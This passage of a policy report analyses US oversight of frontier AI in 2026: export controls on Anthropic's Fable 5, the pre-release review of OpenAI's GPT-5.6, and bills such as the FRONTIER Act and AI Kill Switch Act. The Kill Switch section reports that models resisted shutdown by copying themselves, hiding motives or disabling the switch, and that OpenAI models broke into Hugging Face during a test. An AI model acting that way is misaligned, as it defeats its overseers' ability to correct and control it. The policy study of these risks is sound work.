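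The government held the model back because of its general ability, which the source called "Mythos-like", not because of any particular fault. OpenAI's own figures support the comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn browser flaws into working attacks, and produced about a third as much text. In tests on Chromium and Firefox, it found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble a complete attack.

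The same source said that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before June 12, so the preview may not have been a reaction to Anthropic's experience.

The preview began on June 26, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities, and was starting with trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". About 20 partners took part, according to *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's public wording suggests that officials only knew the partners' names, but Altman had told staff that officials would approve each customer.

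OpenAI complied but objected publicly. It said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It called the preview a short-term step towards wider release while it worked with the administration on the framework and a repeatable process for later models. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* cites a person familiar with the company's thinking, who said it was privately unhappy but expected the arrangement to be temporary.

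During the preview, CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light, and late that night OpenAI announced a public launch for July 9. A White House official rejected that description, saying in a statement, "No such permission is required or granted," and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

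According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and called the government's technical abilities "impressive". He did not identify the changes in that account. His remark still suggests the June review was more consequential than the later review of GPT-6 Astra, after which OpenAI's president said the government had asked for no changes.

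### How long the restrictions lasted and who imposed them

The export controls lasted 18 days, from June 12 to June 30. Fable 5's users lost access for about 19 days, until July 1. The organisations on Lutnick's list regained permission to use Mythos 5 after 14 days. GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in limited preview before its public release. OpenAI has not said when it would otherwise have launched the model, so it is harder to tell how much of that time was a real delay.

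| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export Control Reform Act and export regulations | None; a government request |
| Who acted | Commerce Secretary Lutnick | Two White House offices asked, according to an unnamed source; OpenAI agreed |
| Stage | Three days after release | Before release |
| Stated concern | A reported jailbreak; no reason in the letter | "Mythos-like" hacking ability, according to an unnamed source |
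| Length | 18 days | 13 days |
| Way out | Licence application, negotiation or a lawsuit | Negotiation, or release without agreement |

Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a licence, but applying is a request for permission, not a way to challenge the government's reasons. Anthropic negotiated, while one of its customers went to court. OpenAI had no order to appeal. It could lawfully have launched on the date it chose, but that was two weeks after it had seen what Commerce could do to a competitor.

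### What resembled section 3 of the order

Multiple sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear to Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test case for Trump's order. If so, the government departed from the order's text almost immediately. Anthropic gave the government access before launch, as section 3 envisages, and Lutnick used the phrase "trusted partners" in his letter of June 26. But section 3 has no procedure for withdrawing a model that is already on sale, and it expressly creates no licensing requirement. Commerce acted under an older statute, which the order leaves in place.

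OpenAI's case was closer to the order's process. The company showed officials the model early, limited the first release to trusted partners and told the government who they were. But under the order, the government gets access before the partners do, whereas CAISI was still testing GPT-5.6 while the partners were using it. The developer is also supposed to start the process by asking whether its model is covered, which depends on the NSA Director's threshold. That threshold didn't exist yet in June, so officials relied on a comparison with Mythos. Section 3 also doesn't let the government decide when the partner stage ends, but the reported green light amounted to such a decision.

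At the July hearing, Kessler was asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward. He answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway. About a week earlier, the White House official had described that pathway as entirely voluntary.

### Whether the government singled out Anthropic

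Some critics saw the export controls as punishment, because in June Anthropic was still challenging in court its designation as a supply chain risk by the Department of War. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth celebrated them, writing that "every passing day proves" the Pentagon had been right to remove the company. Just Security noted that the government had not explained why it chose Anthropic, and that this had encouraged speculation that it was targeting the company. According to Rozenshtein, officials reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on models with comparable hacking abilities.

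The request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens that reading, since OpenAI had no such quarrel with the Pentagon, and so does how quickly Commerce settled. Officials may also have worried about foreign access. Semafor had reported that they were concerned about Mythos reaching partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. An export rule addresses that problem much better than it addresses a jailbreak, which Americans can use as easily as anyone else.

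OpenAI got a request and time to plan, while Anthropic got a compulsory order on a Friday evening after a disputed exchange of calls. The companies' conduct may explain part of the difference. Timing may too, because a government is less able to wait when it learns of a flaw in a product already in use. Other developers seem to have released models as usual. Meta, which was not among the five companies with testing agreements in May, and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, both released updated models in the same week as GPT-5.6. Axios described both companies as trying to catch up with the leaders, so their models may not have been capable enough to worry officials.

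## Whether the review is voluntary

Order 14409 lets a developer ignore section 3. The developer doesn't have to ask whether its model is covered, and if it is, the developer can still refuse the government access and release the model the next day. Critics on the left and right doubt that a large company could do this safely. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce took Fable 5 off the market under an export statute, since the order itself gave the department no such power.

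### What section 3(c) rules out

Section 3(c) of the Federal Register text provides that nothing in section 3 "shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new AI models. Each of these would require a company to get official permission before it acts.

Section 3(c) only limits how officials may read section 3. If the NSA told a developer that section 3 obliged it to wait 30 days, the developer could point to 3(c) and go ahead. But 3(c) does not forbid licensing under some other law, and section 5(a) preserves the powers that statutes already give agencies. Commerce can still impose export controls, and departments can still decide which companies to buy from.

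The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* calls the June directive "the mandatory preclearance regime that order disclaimed". This is wrong as a matter of law, because Commerce relied on a different authority and acted after Fable 5 was already on sale. It more fairly describes the effect on Anthropic, which needed a licence to serve foreign users ten days after the president disclaimed licensing.

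Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A company could not sue officials simply for breaching section 3(c), so section 3(c) restrains them only if the White House enforces it.

Trump issued the order under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States", without naming a statute, whereas Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act for its reporting duties. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that Trump could not lawfully have made the review compulsory without invoking an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress. Courts would quickly block a permit system that had neither. If so, 3(c) gave up little, and a later order removing it would not give him the authority he lacked. The argument is convincing about a general licensing scheme, but in June Commerce found a statute at least plausible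 enough to stop one company's model for 18 days.

### The de facto licensing argument

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes the fullest case that the review is voluntary in name only. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner accepts that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that together the steps let officials set the standard a model must meet, choose who gets it early and decide when the public can have it.

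Critics on the right reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day GPT-5.6 went into limited preview, describes the order as establishing "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Adam Thierer of R Street described the framework in similar terms in August.

Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A developer that refuses a review, or releases a model against officials' wishes, risks a costly penalty.
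2. Officials use or threaten that penalty to make developers cooperate with the review.
3. Developers therefore delay or restrict their models until officials are satisfied.
4. If companies wait for official approval in practice, they are subject to licensing, even though no law requires it.

### What refusing might cost

No company is publicly known to have refused a review under the framework, so any penalty for refusing can only be guessed from other disputes. Officials took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market for 18 days, and the Pentagon had earlier declared the company a supply chain risk after a quarrel over contract terms. But Anthropic had given the government access to Fable 5 before launch, so its experience isn't evidence that officials punish companies for refusing a review. It does show that they can take a model off the market even when the company has cooperated beforehand.

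Even a short interruption is expensive. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser quoted in Willison (2026), explains that developers earn back much of the enormous cost of training a model in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. If that period lasts four months, an 18-day ban takes up 15% of it. Ball has an interest in this argument because he is moving to OpenAI, as he announced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, but the same arithmetic applies to any developer whose lead is short.

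The Brennan Center reads the order as letting developers release their models despite the government's concerns, but it thinks developers know they could face legal and financial consequences. A government request can therefore influence developers even if no official threatens them.

### Whether the penalties are tied to the review

In July, Jeffrey Kessler warned House members that his bureau could restrict models if companies did not follow the order's pathway. His warning is the best evidence of a link between the review and restrictions on models. Kessler spoke on the record, and his bureau had administered the controls on Anthropic.

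Lutnick's letter lifting the controls cited promises from Anthropic, including one to coordinate with the government on future models, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The promises may all be sensible, but Anthropic negotiated them while the government was blocking its main product, so its cooperation on later models is poor evidence that pre-release review is voluntary.

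The administration says it was responding to one emergency. A senior White House official told Politico anonymously that officials used export controls only as "a last resort", after hours of pleading with Anthropic to cooperate. This supports the view that officials were worried about a particular jailbreak and had no general plan to license models. It also suggests that they would not have restricted the model if Anthropic had done as they asked.

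An official has publicly linked penalties to the review, but there is no known case of the government penalizing a developer for declining to take part.

### Whether companies change their releases

On the day OpenAI began the limited preview of GPT-5.6, Sam Altman called it "bad news" and wrote that the government had asked for it "instead of the open access launch we were planning on". His post, which Conner quotes, suggests that much or all of the 13-day preview was a real delay. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI also described complying as the best way to work with the administration towards wider access, which implies that the release date was not OpenAI's decision alone.

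OpenAI's reasons for agreeing are less clear. Conner calls it "certain" that the company took note of what had happened to Anthropic. That seems likely, but it is an inference. Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before June 12.

There is less evidence from after the framework was completed. OpenAI said it delayed GPT-6 Astra because of its own work on safeguards, and its president said the government had not asked for any changes. Altman's remark that "of course" the company took part could mean that it found the review useful or saw no realistic alternative.

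The argument is therefore strong for GPT-5.6 in June but unproven for the framework that followed. "Licensing" may also be too generous a term for what happened in June, because officials had much of the power that a licensing system gives without the rules that usually limit it. Licence applicants can normally read the requirements and appeal against a refusal. The Foundation for American Innovation complained that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements. Saif Khan, a technology adviser under Biden, called it an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks to Politico reported by PYMNTS. Companies that wanted to join the GPT-5.6 preview had no way to apply, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

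### The case that participation is voluntary

The government's defenders can point to a clause in the order that expressly disclaims compulsion, which the administration could have left out. Trump also cut the access window from 90 days to 30, which makes joining much less burdensome. David Sacks, who had warned in May that voluntary vetting would become de facto licensing, welcomed the version with the 30-day window. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR noted that the order imposed no new mandates and called a voluntary framework "a workable starting point".

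Companies also have their own reasons to take part. Government testers may find a dangerous ability before customers or criminals do, and the NSA knows things about foreign hackers that no developer can learn alone. A developer may also want government contracts, or sympathetic treatment after an accident. The Congressional Research Service expects participants to work more closely on security with defence and civilian agencies, but they may also face more probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of attacks on its safeguards.

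The earlier testing agreements are good evidence that these incentives are real. Five leading developers had signed up before the export controls on Fable 5, two of them almost two years earlier. But the agreements did not require developers to hold back a model until officials were satisfied. Companies were clearly willing to have their models tested, but the agreements don't show whether they would freely choose to wait for the results.

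An OpenAI executive told Politico that the company planned to press for mandatory evaluations of advanced systems, because no single lab should make such decisions alone. Just Security sees self-interest in this, arguing that leading developers gain legitimacy from a partnership with the White House and help write rules that keep competitors out. The order sets no limit on how long a model may stay with trusted partners, so the government and a developer could in theory keep it there indefinitely. The leading companies would then be willing participants, and the burden would fall on companies outside the arrangement. This account explains OpenAI's enthusiasm for evaluations better than it explains the company's complaint in June that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

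The government's defenders see the events of June as the use of unusual powers against specific risks. The export lawyer Loveless sets out their case in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Export controls have long applied to software and other intangible technology, and a frontier model has both civilian and military uses. If officials believe that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical argument later. Even Conner concedes that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

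The timing also supports this argument. In June, the agencies had neither a benchmark nor a framework, so officials had to improvise. Since the framework was completed, no other American model is publicly known to have faced export controls like those used on Fable 5. That is encouraging, but the period is short, and the developer cooperated in the only publicly confirmed review since then.

### The complaint that developers can simply decline

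Other critics think the review is too weak because it is voluntary. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote, in a post quoted by Forlini, that "secret, voluntary rules" cannot regulate the world's most important technology. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are narrow or the review is too short to find the risks.

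The order also has no procedure for resolving disagreements. If the 30 days run out before officials finish testing, or if they find a flaw that the developer considers minor, nothing in section 3 stops the release. The Brennan Center wants the government to keep enough leverage to slow or stop a dangerous model, and argues that only Congress can create and fund an independent authority to do this. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* says the leaked terms don't seem to address many of the core concerns about AI safety.

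The criticism that developers can ignore the review and the argument that it is a de facto licence can both be right about different companies, although they seem to contradict each other. Anthropic and OpenAI need foreign customers, government goodwill and predictable launch dates, so they have a lot to lose from a dispute with the government. A developer with little overseas business and no federal contracts has less to lose, and a Chinese developer may have almost nothing to lose. The pressure to take part therefore depends on how much a dispute could hurt a company, which is not necessarily related to how dangerous its model is.

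### What would settle the question

The clearest test would come if the developer of an obviously covered model declined the review or released the model over officials' objections. If the developer then kept its contracts and its foreign customers, the White House's description of the review as voluntary would be much more credible. If the government instead imposed export controls without a separate finding about the model's risks, critics would have strong evidence that the review is not voluntary.

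Documents could settle sooner whether the review is voluntary. A message telling a company that its contracts or export treatment depended on taking part would be strong evidence of compulsion, as would a term in the framework requiring developers to wait for clearance. Records showing that companies had negotiated shorter reviews, declined some reviews or launched before officials finished would suggest that the review is voluntary. The framework's text alone could not rule out that officials pressured companies by phone.

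Launch dates are much weaker evidence. A developer may delay a launch because officials have frightened it, because officials have found a real problem, or because its own safeguards aren't ready, and outsiders can't tell which reason applies.

### What a company could challenge in court

The less formal the government's action, the harder it is to challenge in court. A finding that a model is covered imposes no legal duty, so a judge would have little to review. A request to delay a launch is also difficult to challenge if the company agrees to it. The company would have to show that officials had coerced it, and it would be suing the agencies it must negotiate with over its next release.

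A government threat can be unlawful even without a formal order. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private parties to punish or suppress speech. To rely on that ruling, a developer would first have to persuade a court that releasing a model is speech.

It is unclear whether the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, covers model weights. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think it likely covers a model's algorithms and the text people produce with it, but not its weights. They draw on a 1990s case in which Daniel Bernstein challenged a licensing requirement for publishing encryption software. A federal district court accepted that the software was speech. An appeals court later distinguished it from machine-readable code that only instructs a computer, which weights resemble more closely. The case never became binding precedent.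 Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, also finds the status of weights unclear, but recommends that any licensing regime include First Amendment protections.

Mark and Scher expect courts to tolerate an approval system with proper procedural safeguards, even if models count as speech. They see agencies' legal authority as the larger obstacle. Under the major questions doctrine, agencies need clear permission from Congress before they decide matters of great economic or political importance, so a general approval system would require a new statute. This supports Just Security's argument about the order.

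An export-control letter is a better target for a lawsuit because it is a legal command with penalties attached. Anthropic could have argued that using a model remotely is not an export. The Harvard Law Review essay counters the theory that the model's answers are the controlled technology by pointing out that those answers don't exist until someone asks for them, and that the Commerce Department has said potential access is not a release. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) also doubted that the directive would survive a lawsuit by Anthropic, partly because Commerce had used its authority in an ad hoc way.

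The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that normally lets companies challenge agency actions as arbitrary. That leaves companies mainly with claims that officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. Courts are also slow compared with a model's commercial life. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after one of Anthropic's customers sued, before any known ruling on whether they were lawful.

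Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that winning an argument in court may not bring quick relief, which gives a company with a new model to sell good reason to negotiate. According to the Brennan Center, a federal judge concluded that the supply chain designation was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. But Forecast International described the designation as still in force on June 15, and the litigation was continuing in July.

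### Political favouritism

Officials who can delay a model, or help choose who receives it first, can also favour friends and punish critics. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warned before the order that vetting would let an administration extract concessions from developers. Some concessions might serve the public at first, but later ones could restrict speech.

Conner suggests that the administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election while excluding the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Conner also finds it easy to imagine officials secretly demanding changes to what a model will say. No public evidence shows that any of these hypothetical cases has happened.

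The treatment of Anthropic comes closest to a documented case. R Street objected to the selective use of export controls "on a disfavored firm" three months into Anthropic's legal fight with the Pentagon. The judge's finding of abuse makes it reasonable to suspect that officials were targeting the company, but the finding concerned a designation under different powers, not the review of a model. Steptoe quotes Ball, who called the export controls "simply cartoonish" but could not tell whether officials were targeting Anthropic or were just extremely hawkish about national security. The later request to OpenAI fits the second explanation better.

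The Brennan Center raises a different concern, that developers can plead their case directly with the president. Some had donated large sums to Trump or to projects linked to him while lobbying for exemptions from regulation. Donations and access create an opportunity for favours, but nobody has publicly shown that a donor got a shorter review or an earlier place among the trusted partners. Outsiders would struggle to detect such favours, because the government has not published a list of the models it has reviewed, and the list of organisations that received GPT-5.6 early is also private.

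## Bills and pledges that would add to the review or replace it

Congress could replace informal pressure on developers with written rules, including a stated test for holding back a model and a way to appeal. Members introduced two bills in July that would do part of this, and Anthropic later circulated its own draft. None had become law by early December 2026. Pending bills lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce theirs.

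In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the closest thing to a compulsory version of the review. Under their proposal, developers would have to submit any model trained with more than a set amount of compute to the Energy Department for testing before selling it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The main proposals of 2026 rely instead on private auditors or emergency powers.

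### The Great American AI Act draft

On June 4, two days after Trump signed the order, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Sponsors circulate such drafts for comment before introducing a bill. The first title of the draft covers the governance of frontier AI. The draft was 269 pages long and would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

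Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws. The Institute for Law & AI reports that Trahan cited Mythos's hacking abilities as a reason for joining him. An earlier attempt to override state laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

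The new draft was narrower but still met opposition. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, strongly opposed it.

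Obernolte and Trahan are not known to have introduced the full draft. On July 23, they and four colleagues from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which they had developed as part of that draft, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026).

### The FRONTIER Act

As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would put oversight under a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Trahan told Nolan that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". The bill doesn't mention the NSA or the framework, so the voluntary review could continue alongside it. The two sponsors had earlier proposed giving CAISI $100 million and a role in licensing auditors, but the bill includes neither.

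The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It makes no exception for open-weight models. A company's duties depend on its revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

- Any developer of a frontier model must publish a report on the model, including its risk assessments, no later than release.
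- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending must also publish a safety plan, follow it, and hire an outside auditor each year to check that it did.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also retain a licensed private verifier to judge whether the plan is good enough.

The bill's compute threshold is a serious weakness. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in early December that most of the company's 2026 Claude models fell below 10^26 operations, so by his account the bill's rules for individual models would not apply to them. The bill would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it as training methods improve.

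The verifiers would have wide access to a company's staff, systems and unredacted records. They would report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The company would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The government would not normally test models itself, though it could demand an extra assessment at any time. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. People harmed by such a model could sue the verifier only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

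The bill would not require a developer to get a verifier's approval or wait 30 days before a launch. It would, however, cover models that a company uses internally and never plans to release. The order's access window does not apply to such models. Under the bill, the two larger groups of developers would normally send the government a summary of the risks from internal use every three months.

The bill would also partly fill the framework's gap on incident reporting. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical incident, such as losing control of a model or discovering that someone had stolen its weights. If the incident threatened imminent death or serious injury, they would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. The reports to the Under Secretary would be confidential. The Under Secretary would give Congress and the president only anonymised, combined information, once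 a year from 2028.

#### Emergency orders

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The harm would have to exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model would also have to contribute in one of several ways, such as helping to make a biological or cyber weapon, attacking computers without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

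In an urgent case, the Secretary could issue a provisional order before completing that finding. It would take effect at once and last up to 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, where Commerce would have to present its evidence. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding.

A court could not review a provisional order until Commerce had issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. Lutnick's controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a ban of similar length under the bill could begin and end before any judge considered whether the evidence justified it. But each order would have to describe the danger, any available remedy and the conditions for lifting the restriction, whereas Anthropic got no reasons in Lutnick's letter. Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days.

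The bill would make this procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still try to avoid the procedure by giving a different reason for a restriction. Commerce's June letter relied partly on a rule about foreign military-intelligence services, and a future Secretary could argue that the bill didn't cover a restriction on that ground.

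Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress wants any restriction on a model to come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule it. The FRONTIER Act requires disclosure but delays access to the courts and gives Congress no way to overrule a restriction. Conner considers that bill and the AI Kill Switch Act early attempts to address the problem.

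#### Objections and progress in the House

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new duties on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this would override frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. The restriction covers fewer subjects than the June draft's three-year freeze, but it has no end date. States would keep some influence because their attorneys general could sue to enforce parts of the federal law.

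After the Hugging Face breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, sought to add language on keeping models contained and to get a committee vote in September, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026), records no action after the bill was referred to committees on July 23, and no later action is publicly known. House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

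### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a narrower bill in July. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off particular users or shut down the whole system. The Department of Homeland Security would write and enforce the rules through CISA.

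The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. It applies only to companies that offer such a system to others as a service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A developer that only published a model's weights would therefore not be covered, though it could not switch off other people's copies even if it were.

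Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours under the FRONTIER Act. Reportable incidents would include a model resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage through unintended behaviour. Nonpublic information in the reports would be exempt from federal and state open-records laws.

Once officials determined that an incident had occurred, they could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. They could not use this power to block a launch over a test result. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department would have five days to answer. The company could also go to a federal appeals court and, unlike under the FRONTIER Act, would not have to wait for a final order. Ignoring a shutdown order could cost up to $20 million a day.

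The bill's definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, so the company could argue that it had nothing to report. Officials could answer that the bill describes red-teaming as done in a controlled environment and that the models had left it. Congress should clarify the definition, because several of the year's best-known incidents began in tests.

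Semafor raised a more basic doubt, noting that models had already tried to avoid being switched off by copying themselves, hiding their motives or disabling the switch. That is a reason to test shutdown systems against uncooperative models rather than abandon such systems. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, argued in a statement published by Rep. Lieu's office that companies able to stop their models would win customers' trust and release products faster. CISA's capacity is another problem, because the agency would have to verify compliance after losing about a third of its staff. The bill is not known to have advanced since its introduction.

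### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been sharing with congressional offices. To suspend a model under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

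Anthropic's draft differs from the FRONTIER Act mainly in that a model would stay available until a judge agreed to block it, whereas the Act would let Commerce stop a model first and defend the decision later. The court would decide without deferring to Commerce or the model's evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft didn't require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

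The June dispute shows why Anthropic would want a judge to decide first. Commerce would have had to present its evidence about the Fable 5 jailbreak, and Anthropic could have answered with its tests showing that other models produced the same results. But that jailbreak was narrow. If a model were helping people attack hospitals, even a few days of argument could allow more harm, and the government might not be able to prove its case until the damage had begun. A short emergency suspension followed by quick court review would handle both situations better than either bill does.

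Anthropic's draft would also have outside evaluators check models, but they would only have to register with Commerce. Developers could pay evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, and evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. The FRONTIER Act's licences are meant to prevent this. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so stronger federal rules would need another act of Congress.

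Anthropic's June policy proposal, the Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026), listed licensing evaluators among the functions federal law might take over, and called for any limit on state law to be narrow. Quartz (2026) reported that the proposal also called for mandatory independent testing of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and for government power to block or delay dangerous ones. The October draft kept the testing, dropped evaluator licensing, and made the blocking power much harder to use.

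The draft would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, much as the FRONTIER Act would. It would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make dangerous models harder to stop than under existing law. Hashim agreed with much of the criticism but found some provisions better than the FRONTIER Act's, including those on company security, containment failures and AI systems that automate AI research.

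An Anthropic spokesperson called the draft's contents "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said that congressional offices had wanted to see its ideas written as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted in law. He conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

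This did not satisfy Mowshowitz (2026), who argued in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that circulating a bill shows lawmakers what compromise a company would accept. The objection is fair, because legislators could now cite a leading safety-focused company in support of weaker rules. No member of Congress is known to have introduced the draft, and Anthropic is not known to have published a revision.

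### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On September 29, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page safety pledge after a meeting at the White House. Press reports call it either the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*) or the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

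The pledge asks each company to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and after release. They cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from entering computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
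3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The document says lawmakers might eventually enact the measures, but it creates no legal duty, and nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center replied that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

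The pledge differs from the framework mainly in who examines the model and what they look for. A company's auditor lacks the NSA's classified tests and intelligence on foreign hackers, and the pledge doesn't require the auditor to report to the government or the public. But an auditor can look at how a company handles a model during training, months before the access window opens. The pledge also covers more dangers than the classified benchmark, including a model's unprompted behaviour.

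The two arrangements could therefore work together. If auditors shared their findings with government testers, the testers would know which earlier results to compare with their own. The order doesn't require this sharing, and published accounts of the pledge don't mention such a requirement. The pledge doesn't let an auditor delay a launch, so its value depends largely on whether boards act on unfavorable reports.

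### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. On the day of the companies' pledge, Trump had ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

The choice of Clayton revives part of the argument from May, when the National Cyber Director's office wanted to put an AI evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence. Section 3 of Order 14409 gives the Director of National Intelligence no named part, but that official oversees the NSA, so the new role could bring influence over the review without any change to the order.

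There is no public evidence that Clayton's force has taken over the classified benchmark, the decision on which models are covered, or the testing. Trump is not known to have amended the order, so its division of the work still stands. The force may coordinate the agencies or set wider policy, but its announcement alone doesn't show that it examines models.

### Trump's autumn statements and the prospects for a law

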